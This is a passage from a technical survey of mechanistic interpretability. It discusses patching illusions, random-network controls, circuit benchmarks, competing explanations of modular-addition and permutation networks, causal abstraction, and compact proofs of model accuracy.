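Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is 1 when the answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but nothing later in the network uses it. The second would change the answer to "Mary" if it were 1, but it is 0 on every ordinary prompt. The network therefore uses neither neuron to choose the name on ordinary prompts.

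An experimenter now patches the direction that combines the two neurons equally, copying its value from a "Mary" prompt into a "John" prompt. This sets the neurons' sum to 1, its value on the "Mary" prompt, and leaves the difference between them at −1, its value on the "John" prompt. The first neuron therefore becomes 0 and the second becomes 1. The answer changes to "Mary" because the patch has activated a dormant pathway, but the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the direction normally carries the name.

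In a reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers some explanations most people would accept. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The two sides disagree about how to classify such cases and how common they are. But the two-neuron example shows that a successful patch along one direction does not by itself prove that the network normally uses that direction.

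### Random networks as a control

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found apparent brain activity related to the task because it tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number that would look significant by chance.

Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same problem, and demonstrate it on a version of BERT with random weights. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for activation patterns that correlated with whether a review was positive. Several correlations passed the usual significance test, although the network had never been trained. They would no longer be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

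A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the text from a network's activations. In one experiment, a probe predicted sentiment better than chance from the activations of a network with random weights. This is possible because random layers still pass on information about which words are in the sentence. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is available, but not that training built a mechanism to extract it.

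Méloux and colleagues therefore compared each trained network with 100 randomised versions of it. If *r* of the 100 score at least as well as the trained network, the probability of getting such a result from a random network is about (1 + *r*)/101. They tried this on three kinds of probe:

- For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks.
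- For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers did better than the random networks.
- For the locations of places, the word embeddings in Pythia-160m already accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in coordinates. This fell to about 38 per cent after random layers, while the trained final layers did significantly better than random ones.

The finding about locations survived, but much of the geographic information was present before the layers had done anything.

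Sparse autoencoders face a similar problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares autoencoders trained on ordinary Pythia models with others trained on randomised ones. In many settings, the two groups of autoencoders had similar scores for reconstruction and for automatic descriptions of their dictionary items. A high average description score is therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder has found what the model learned.

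Méloux and colleagues propose treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured errors. They would test the result against alternatives such as random weights, shuffled labels or a partly trained network, and report how much it varies with the data and random seeds. If several explanations fit equally well, the researchers would report them all.

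In the example with units A and B, the usual faithfulness test checks only the output when everything outside the circuit is off, and three circuits pass: A alone, B alone, and both together. If the test also checks what happens when an experimenter forces A or B to a particular value, only the circuit with both units passes. Choosing good checks is much harder in a large network, where nobody knows in advance which parts can replace one another.

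These controls need not take much computation, since 20 random versions are enough to reach the conventional 5 per cent significance level. But Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network a low bar, and they do not intend the proposal for exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses instead of testing them. The proposal would require researchers to disclose their choice of questions, but it cannot stop them from choosing questions that favour their own explanation.

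### Benchmarks with known or shared answers

Researchers can compare methods more fairly by running them on the same tasks. Mueller and colleagues built *MIB* for this purpose, using four tasks: indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. They tested four ordinary language models and one model trained to implement a known circuit for the indirect object task.

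For the ordinary models, the benchmark measures how well circuits of different sizes reproduce the model's behaviour. If *m* is the logit difference between two possible answers, the faithfulness of circuit *C* in network *N* is

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)),

where ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the model. The circuit-model distance is the average gap between *f* and 1 across circuit sizes, so lower is better.

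For the model with a known circuit, the benchmark measures how well a method ranks the circuit's connections above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking should score about 0.5.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Indirect objects, Llama-3.1 8B (lower is better) | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B (lower is better) |
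|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Attribution patching, a fast approximation | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| A more accurate approximation, using integrated gradients | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

The best methods do far better than random choices. But patching each connection in turn scored best at reproducing outputs on GPT-2 small and did worse than random at finding the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues ran this slow method on fewer examples, which may partly explain the result. The method also measures each connection separately, so it can miss the effect of removing several together. The two scores come from different models, but they are a reason not to assume that a method that reproduces outputs well has also found the right connections.

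*MIB* also tests whether methods can find a particular internal variable, such as the carried 1 in addition. In Llama-3.1 8B, the best method, which learns a direction using examples of the expected result, correctly predicted the effect of changing the carried 1 in 65 per cent of cases at its best layer. The figure was 58 per cent for selecting individual numbers from the layer's activations and 55 per cent for selecting sparse autoencoder features. Autoencoder features were generally no better than raw activations in this part of the benchmark. The best method still failed in 35 per cent of cases, so either the model does not always carry a 1 in this way or the method did not fully isolate it.

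Later work has improved on these methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well for finding circuits. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) introduces JuntaLearner, a method that takes interactions between components into account. It was tested on 12 combinations of model and task from *MIB*, each scored as one minus the circuit-model distance. JuntaLearner's total was 9.1 out of a possible 12, compared with 1.0 for a rival method, MAttr.

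MAttr did better on a different *MIB* measure, which rewards circuits for performing well even if they outperform the full model. A circuit can outperform the model by leaving out parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. Leaving them out may be useful for finding what helps a model succeed, but it is a fault in an explanation of everything the model does.

Most of these benchmarks test whether a method can find the right components, not whether anyone can explain what those components do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for explaining components, with 84 artificial circuits and 163 component descriptions. AI agents proposed a role for each component and tested it with interventions. Their explanations were useful, but none of the four language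 models behind the agents was consistently the best.

Famous circuits make poor test questions for interpretability agents, because the answers are in published papers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes GPT-5's description of the indirect-object circuit, which lists the "canonical heads" from earlier publications and wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. An agent could score highly on this circuit by remembering the literature, without examining the model.

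## Whether one behaviour has one correct explanation

Two different explanations of the same behaviour might both pass every test that researchers apply. This can happen because two networks reach the same answers in different ways, or because two teams explain the same network differently. Researchers have found both problems in the small networks they understand best, including those that do modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face.

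### Averaging points instead of adding angles

The clock algorithm places each number on a circle and adds the angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that some networks trained to add use a different method, which the researchers named the pizza algorithm. These networks also place the numbers on a circle, but they average the two points, which usually gives a point inside the circle.

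On an ordinary clock face, 3 is at 90° and 5 is at 150°. The point halfway between them is at 120°, and doubling that angle gives 240°, where 8 is. For 12 and 8, the halfway point is in the opposite direction, at 300°. Doubling this gives 600°, or 240° after a full turn, which is again 8.

The clock algorithm has to multiply coordinates, which a transformer can do with its attention heads. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*, so subtracting one absolute value from another approximately doubles the angle. Neurons can easily compute absolute values, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). The resulting score for each possible answer *c* is

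|cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)).

The second factor is the clock algorithm's score. The first is the distance of the halfway point from the centre, and it shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle. Modulo 12, with a single frequency and steps of 30°, the scores for four pairs that add up to 8 are:

| Numbers | Difference | Score for 8 | Score for 7 or 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
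| 4 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 3 and 5 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 2 and 6 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 1 and 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Since 1 and 7 are opposite each other, their halfway point is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. The halfway point of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the network cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8, even though the sums are 8 and 10.

Like a clock network, a pizza network therefore needs several frequencies. Using several helps only partly modulo 12. Frequency 2 puts 1 and 7 at the same point, which restores a strong score, but it also puts 2 and 8 at the same point, so the answers 2 and 8 tie. Zhong and colleagues used addition modulo 59, where no two numbers are exactly opposite or share a point. For numbers that differ by 29, the first factor is only 0.03 at frequency 1 but almost 1 at frequency 2.

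Zhong and colleagues saw these weak spots in a real pizza network when they kept only one of its circles. Its accuracy was 32.8 per cent, and it always failed for certain differences between the two numbers. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for a clock network with three circles. On single circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the pizza network's scores, and the clock formula accounted for about 75 per cent. A wrong formula can therefore fit a network fairly well if it shares a factor with the right one.

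### Which algorithm a network learns

To find out when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues introduced a setting called the attention rate. At 0, the network gives every position the same fixed attention, and at 1 it uses ordinary learned attention. Networks mostly learned the pizza algorithm at low rates and the clock algorithm at high rates, with a sharp change between them. In wider networks, the change came at a higher rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that widening a network improves its linear layers more than its attention, which favours the pizza algorithm.

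Zhong and colleagues also suggest that networks near the boundary run both algorithms at once, using the clock on some circles and the pizza on others, so there may be no single answer to which algorithm even one network uses. Many networks did not clearly fit either description. About 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which they left for future study.

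### Two explanations of the same permutation networks

In the next dispute, two teams studied the same kind of network trained on the same task, combining permutations. A permutation is a way of reordering a set of items, and five cards have 120 of them. The network receives two permutations and has to output the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the network represents each permutation as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. To score a possible answer *c*, it multiplies their product by the matrix that undoes *c* and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. If *c* is right, the permutations cancel and leave the identity matrix, for which this sum is largest. The clock algorithm is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

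Each permutation group has several basic sets of matrices that a network could use for this task. In the main network that Chughtai and colleagues examined, two of these sets accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the output scores, and removing the remaining variation did not raise the loss. Networks from different training runs used different sets, so the researchers concluded that networks share a general algorithm but carry it out in somewhat arbitrary ways.

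In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues copied this set-up and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They proposed that each neuron checks a simple fact about the combined permutation, such as whether card 1 ends up in position 5.

Card 1 ends up in position 5 only if the first permutation sends it to some position and the second moves the card in that position to position 5. A neuron can check for this match by adding two numbers. The first permutation contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where it sends card 1. The second contributes the negative of the number for the position whose card it moves to position 5. The total is zero only if the positions match, so when the neuron fires, card 1 is not in position 5. Enough checks of this kind identify the combined permutation.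 The permutations that put a given card in a given position form a *coset*, so the researchers called this a coset circuit.

Stander and colleagues tested their explanation on 128 networks. ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so they predicted that replacing it with an absolute value would make the checks more reliable. Accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell, which the matrix explanation did not predict. They also argued that the output scores only look like the product of matrices, because counting the cosets that two permutations share gives similar numbers.

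### What decided the permutation dispute

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found structure that both earlier teams had missed. The matrices rearrange a small set of arrows, much as rotating a tetrahedron rearranges its corners. A neuron built from such a set has both properties the earlier teams had found. Each team had correctly described individual neurons, but neither had fully explained how the neurons combine to give the answer.

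The new account also explained why networks in the earlier results learned one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another set of the same size. Wu and colleagues showed that the first set needs at least five arrows and the second at least ten. The network needs a neuron for every pair of arrows, so a complete circuit takes at least 25 neurons for the first set and at least 100 for the second.

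More interventions could not easily have settled the dispute. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network that they knew cosets could not explain, the results pointed in the same direction as before. They instead tested whether each explanation could help prove that a network was accurate:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far its score for the right answer exceeds every other score.
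3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. If the lead in step 2 is larger than the difference in step 3, the real network must be right on that input.

A good explanation makes it possible to guarantee a network's accuracy faster than by running the network on every pair of permutations. Across 100 networks trained on permutations of five items, checking every pair took 2.20 seconds on average, while the proof based on arrows took 0.75 seconds. The arrow proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks. The proof based on cosets gave no guarantee for any of the 100. The matrix explanation could not provide a useful guarantee either, because it did not explain how the neurons carry out the multiplication.

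This is strong evidence for the unified account, but only in the networks where the proof succeeds. The proof gave no guarantee for roughly half of the networks studied, and many of those lacked part of the proposed structure. The failure of the coset proof is weaker evidence against the coset explanation, since Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made overly pessimistic assumptions when turning that explanation into a proof.

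### One abstract algorithm for addition

A similar reconciliation may be possible for the clock and the pizza. McCracken and colleagues argue that both are versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder leaves a set of candidates, and only 10 is in both sets.

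In the approximate version, a neuron responds to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle. Together, the groups for all the frequencies favour one number. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for this number to lead the others by a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies that networks learned followed this pattern for clocks, pizzas and networks without attention. In many networks, replacing the neurons' activity with simple waves did not reduce accuracy.

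Two explanations can therefore disagree about the details of a computation and agree at a more abstract level, just as two programs can implement the same search procedure but store their data differently. However, any two networks will agree if the description is vague enough. "Both add correctly" is true of the clock and the pizza but does not explain either. The remainder account is more informative because it predicts the number of frequencies, and that prediction could have been wrong. But we need the more detailed explanation to predict which sums a network will get wrong when only one circle remains.

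Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, challenged the claim that the details differ. They took a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the inputs to neurons that shared a frequency. In both networks these inputs formed the same flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99 per cent of the variation. Neurons in both networks also responded most strongly when *a* and *b* were close together, which was supposed to distinguish pizza networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

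The 2025 result is good evidence against two entirely separate algorithms, but it does not show that the networks are alike in every way. Zhong and colleagues found that when only one circle was left, the clock network remained equally accurate at all distances between the numbers, while the pizza network did not. The two findings can both be true, despite seeming to conflict, because the teams measured different things. The networks could supply input to their neurons in the same way and still differ in how they turn the neurons' activity into scores.

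### Matching a network to an algorithm

To decide whether two networks follow the same algorithm, we need to define what it means for a network to follow an algorithm. The most developed definition comes from causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) propose in *Causal Abstraction* as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's activations can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. Millière and Buckner note that, in practice, researchers aim for an approximate match when they study large models.

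In the indirect object task, for example, a model completes text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". A simple algorithm could store whether the giver's name came first or second, then output the other name. Replacing the stored value with one from a sentence where the first person is the giver should change the answer from "Juana" to "Kristi".

The stored value may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first apply a reversible function, called an *alignment map*, to rewrite a layer's activations in a form where one part should hold the variable. They replace that part with the same part computed from another sentence, reverse the map, and let the network continue. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

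If the map leaves the activations unchanged, the researchers are assuming that particular neurons hold the variable. If the map is linear, they are assuming that the variable corresponds to certain directions in the layer's activation space. The definition also allows any nonlinear map that is reversible.

### When the mapping does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the definition almost empty. If the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm that solves a task can be perfectly matched to any network under five assumptions:

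- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of text.
- No two inputs produce identical activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second assumption. If every input produces different activations in each layer, a complicated enough map can recover the input from those activations and compute the algorithm's variables from it. After a swap, the map can produce activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. The map then contains the algorithm, so we learn very little about the network from the match.

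Experiments with language models suggest that the problem is practical as well as theoretical. Sutter and colleagues tried to match the algorithm for "Juana" and "Kristi" to Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Using non-linear maps, they matched it perfectly to models with random weights, which could not do the task. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but their most complex map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly at every stage of training.

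An obvious response is to restrict the map, for instance to linear functions. With a linear map, the match became nearly perfect only in the fully trained model and improved roughly in step with the model's own performance. Although this makes linear maps look much more trustworthy, Sutter and colleagues could not justify that intuition formally, and even linear maps sometimes achieved higher accuracy than the model itself. The restriction also assumes that the network stores the variable linearly. If it doesn't, a linear map may miss an algorithm that the network uses.

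Another reply is that a map should work on examples it was not trained on. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on sentences with new names, accuracy was low, which suggests the maps had memorised facts about particular names. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that the learned map will generalise. Testing on new inputs can therefore reveal some false matches without requiring the network to store every variable linearly.

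### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Restricting the map does not guarantee a unique explanation either. Méloux and colleagues showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check a huge number of possible explanations. They call an explanation *identifiable* if it is the only one that satisfies the chosen criteria. Two explanations count as incompatible if they have the same aim and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

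The main example was a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. There are many ways to compute XOR. For instance, a network can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accept either.

The researchers first looked for circuits that gave the right answers on their own, without the rest of the network. They found 85, then listed the ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps. There were about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

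They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might carry them out. Both algorithms passed the intervention test perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements. Researchers who tested only one could easily have concluded that it was the algorithm the network used.

Larger networks generally had more explanations. As the number of neurons per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement by the second. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but did not make the explanation unique.

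We should not use these totals as estimates for language models. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. Many of the explanations also differ only in which neurons they include. However, one counterexample is enough to show that the criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem also occurs outside logic tasks.

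### Several circuits in language models

Recent studies have found the same problem in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that a circuit-finding method can find different circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters when the input examples change. These circuits are interchangeable, even though they look specialised. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined groups of neurons in three families of language models and tested every subset of each group. Alternative explanations were common when the model had low confidence in its answer and rarer when its confidence was high.

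Different circuits can also be a sign that researchers have treated several behaviours as one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from different versions of the same task sometimes shared few connections and worked badly on each other's examples. A circuit fitted to all the examples can score well by combining several mechanisms. Researchers therefore have to test each circuit on the other's examples, as well as compare their connections, to tell whether two circuits are rival explanations of one mechanism or correct explanations of two.

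### How researchers respond

Some philosophers of science accept having several explanations of the same behaviour. Physicists can describe the same motion with either Lagrange's or Hamilton's form of mechanics, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions. The remainder account and the pizza account can also coexist, because they describe addition at different levels. It is harder to accept two explanations at the same level that consist of different steps, as with the XOR network.

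Researchers who want a single explanation can add criteria, such as simplicity. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one in their experiments. They also doubt that an explanation should lose to a completely different one because it uses one more neuron. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out as well as those it includes, and to pass several kinds of test. In the permutation dispute, requiring a proof of accuracy exposed gaps that interventions had missed. Stricter criteria may still leave more than one explanation, or rule out every one that anyone has thought of.

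A more pragmatic response is to require only that an explanation predict what happens when someone intervenes on the network. More than one explanation can then be acceptable, as with the XOR network, where both algorithms correctly predicted the results of the interventions. This suits someone who wants to control a model and does not mind which of two equally accurate explanations they use. But they still have to specify which inputs and interventions the predictions should cover. The maps that Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names, for example, would have passed a test that used only those names.

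## How short and how general an explanation has to be

An explanation has to do more than predict a network's outputs, because a lookup table could do that perfectly. For a network that adds numbers modulo 113, the table would have 12,769 rows, one for each pair of numbers, but nobody could learn from it how the network adds or what would happen if someone removed a neuron. The clock algorithm covers the same pairs in three steps. Researchers therefore want to judge explanations by their brevity and generality as well as their fit, and they have looked for a standard in philosophy of science and mathematics.

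### Explanatory virtues

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) list *explanatory virtues*, properties they regard as signs that an explanation is true. They define several of these using the probability that an explanation *E* gives to a set of observations.

Accuracy is the probability, given *E*, of the observations researchers already had when they came up with *E*, and *fruitfulness* is the probability, given *E*, of observations made later. For example, the circuit for indirect objects was fruitful because researchers used it to predict correctly that repeating "Mary" would make GPT-2 small choose the wrong name more often.

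*Unification* is the ability to connect observations that would otherwise seem separate. For two observations, it is the average value of

log [*P*(*x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> | *E*) / (*P*(*x*<sub>1</sub> | *E*) × *P*(*x*<sub>2</sub> | *E*))].

Suppose two abilities depend on the same attention head, and there is an even chance that someone has removed it. Each ability then fails with probability 1/2, and both fail together with probability 1/2. If each ability had its own head, removed independently with the same probability, both would fail with probability 1/4. With logarithms to base 2, the shared head scores 1 and the separate heads score 0.

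*Simplicity* has at least three possible measures, which give different results for the lookup table. Parsimony is the number of things an explanation mentions, and the table could count as one thing or as 12,769 rows. Conciseness is the length of the description, and writing out all the answers would take about 87,000 bits. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the description. By that measure the table is very simple, because a one-line program that computes (*a* + *b*) mod 113 can print it. No general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so researchers use substitutes.

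The physicist David Deutsch argued that a good explanation is also *hard to vary*. In a Greek myth, winter comes because Persephone has to visit Hades every year, which makes her mother Demeter sad. One could replace any of these characters without changing the prediction. The modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, is much harder to alter, and it correctly predicts that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit would increase

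log *P*(observations | *E*) − *k*(*E*),

where *k* is a measure of complexity. If a detail takes 10 bits to state but improves the fit by only 3, deleting it raises the score by 7. The formula therefore penalises unnecessary details. But replacing Demeter with another goddess leaves the score unchanged, although this is exactly what is wrong with the myth. Requiring every edit to lower the score would exclude the myth, but it would also exclude any explanation containing a word that has an equally short synonym.

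### How interpretability methods rate

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rated several interpretability methods by how well they take each virtue into account. Sparse autoencoders did well on accuracy but only moderately on being hard to vary. Some dictionary items help reconstruct a layer's activations but barely affect the model's output, so researchers could change them freely. Researchers also tend to enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason. Ayonrinde and others had earlier proposed choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest total description, which discourages enlarging it without reason.

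Circuit analysis did well on accuracy and on tracing causes step by step, but poorly on unification and fruitfulness. Researchers usually study one circuit at a time and give no extra credit when the explanations of two tasks share parts. Compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guarantee about a model's accuracy, did best overall. They were the only method to get even a moderate rating for general laws, but they also did poorly on unification. Jaburi has worked on compact proofs himself, so independent ratings would be useful.

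Ayonrinde and Jaburi assigned these ratings using a written rubric with three levels for each virtue, rather than calculating them. The formulas need an explanation that gives a probability to each observation, and a circuit diagram with a few sentences of description usually does not. They count simplicity among the three most important virtues, along with fruitfulness and being hard to vary, but say that how to measure it is still an open question for interpretability. The framework is a good checklist of what an explanation may lack, but it cannot decide between two closely matched explanations that have different strengths.

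### Proving a model's accuracy

Compact proofs give fit and brevity exact meanings. An explanation's fit is the accuracy it helps to prove, and its brevity is measured by the length of the proof. One explanation is better than another if it allows a shorter proof of the same accuracy or an equally long proof of higher accuracy. Wu and colleagues used this method to compare the explanations of the permutation networks. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues had developed it on an easier task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024).

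Each of 151 transformers, trained from different random seeds, learned to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers each had one attention head and no MLP layer, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so 42 gets about 12 times as much attention as 40.

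One way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million possible sequences, which requires no understanding of how it works. Knowing the mechanism lets us skip most of them. The head outputs a weighted average of what it copies from each number, so a mixture of smaller numbers cannot make the model wrong if none of them would do so separately. We therefore only need to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

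Gross and colleagues shortened the proof further by treating all sufficiently small numbers as a group, since the head gives them little attention. Whenever they did not calculate something exactly, they had to assume the worst-case value, which ordinary ablations do not require.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on every model, including these three:

| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
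|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers and assume the worst | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The 95.3 per cent guarantee takes about four million times less calculation than running the model on every sequence. Gross and colleagues also estimated how many numbers each strategy leaves unexplained. Running every sequence leaves about a billion, enough to list the scores of all 64 answers for every sequence. The other two strategies leave about 16,000 and 8,000. Some of the shorter proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of a number. These proofs generally guaranteed higher accuracy in models where this was closer to true, which suggests that more faithful explanations give better guarantees.

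A weak guarantee may come from a poor explanation or from a lack of skill in writing the proof. Without one algebraic trick for estimating the worst case, the strategy in the last row could guarantee only 34.9 per cent, although the proof was about the same length and left about as many values unexplained.

### Small errors that add up

Compact proofs are hard to extend to larger models mainly because every explanation leaves small errors, and a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. Suppose a calculation contains 100 errors, each of 0.01 in either direction. If their directions are random, the total will typically be about 0.1. But a proof that can't rule out all the errors pointing the same way has to allow for a total of 1.

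This happened even in a model with one attention head. Three matrices largely determine where the head attends, and Gross and colleagues replaced each with an approximation that kept only its main pattern. The real error was small, but the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee useless. They could calculate the real error by multiplying out the full matrices, but then the proof would no longer be short.

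Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable explanation of why such errors don't build up. The errors may be unrelated, so that they mostly cancel out. If so, looking for another mechanism will not complete the explanation. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might instead estimate what typically happens, though this would mean losing the guarantee.

### The unexplained layer in modular addition

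Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* that everyone had treated the MLP layer as a black box, even though modular addition seemed to be one of the few tasks that researchers fully understood. Nanda and colleagues had described the layer's inputs and outputs, but not how it turns one into the other. Zhong and colleagues had found that in pizza networks, which average two points on a circle, the layer doubles the angle of the halfway point. They had established this by running the layer on every possible input, so their evidence for this step was in effect a lookup table.

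Yip and colleagues studied pizza networks that add modulo 59. In their main example, the layer has 512 neurons, most of which work at one of four frequencies. Each neuron has its own angle *φ*, which sets the direction of the halfway point that activates it most strongly. The neuron's effect on the possible answers follows a wave whose angle is almost exactly 2*φ*. The neurons' angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

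With infinitely many evenly spread neurons, adding up their contributions would amount to calculating an integral, which is the area under a curve. Leaving out a factor for the distance between *a* and *b*, the integral for one frequency is

∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2 + *φ*)] · cos(*wc* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = (2/3) cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)),

with *φ* running once around the circle. The right-hand side is largest when *c* is the correct answer. A real network has only a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the area with rectangles, as students do when they first learn about integrals. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its height is the value of the curve at the neuron's angle, and its width comes from the neuron's weights.

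The angle doubles because ReLU cuts off the negative half of each neuron's wave. The clipped wave contains a weaker wave of twice the frequency. Since each neuron's output angle is twice its input angle, adding the neurons preserves this faster wave and cancels the rest.

When Yip and colleagues checked every input, the rectangles differed from the true integral by only 3 to 5 per cent, depending on the frequency. They could also prove a limit on the error, of between 48 and 70 per cent, by going through the neurons once without running the network on any input. A limit below 100 per cent is still informative, but these limits are more than ten times the real errors. Yip and colleagues attribute the difference to their incomplete understanding of how the network arranges its rectangles. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and the proof does not account for how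 the resulting errors partly cancel.

They then found something else that nobody had explained. The pizza formula accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in this network's scores, while the formula for the rival clock algorithm accounted for 98 per cent. Most neurons turned out to respond weakly to a second frequency, twice their main one. This adds a term to the scores proportional to

−cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)) · cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)).

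This term helps where the pizza method is weakest, when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. Then *w*(*a*−*b*) is 180°, so −cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)) is 1 and the extra term raises the right answer's score. When the numbers are close together, the pizza score is strong and the extra term reduces it. As a result, the scores depend less on the distance between the numbers and look more like those of a clock network.

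Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and the full pattern did not appear in all of them. In 100 networks, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. In 78 of those 100, the output angles also closely followed the doubling rule at every important frequency.

Whether an explanation is finished depends on which steps it is supposed to cover. "The MLP layer doubles the angle" is enough to predict the network's answers, but it doesn't show how the neurons do this or guarantee what the layer will do without testing every input.

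### Behaviour that may have no short explanation

A behaviour can have a short description only if it follows a pattern. The rule "add -ed" gives the past tense of most English verbs, but "go" becomes "went" and "buy" becomes "bought", and a description of English has to list these exceptions. A language model also has to store many facts that do not follow from one another. For example, the name of Australia's capital, Canberra, cannot be derived from the word "Australia".

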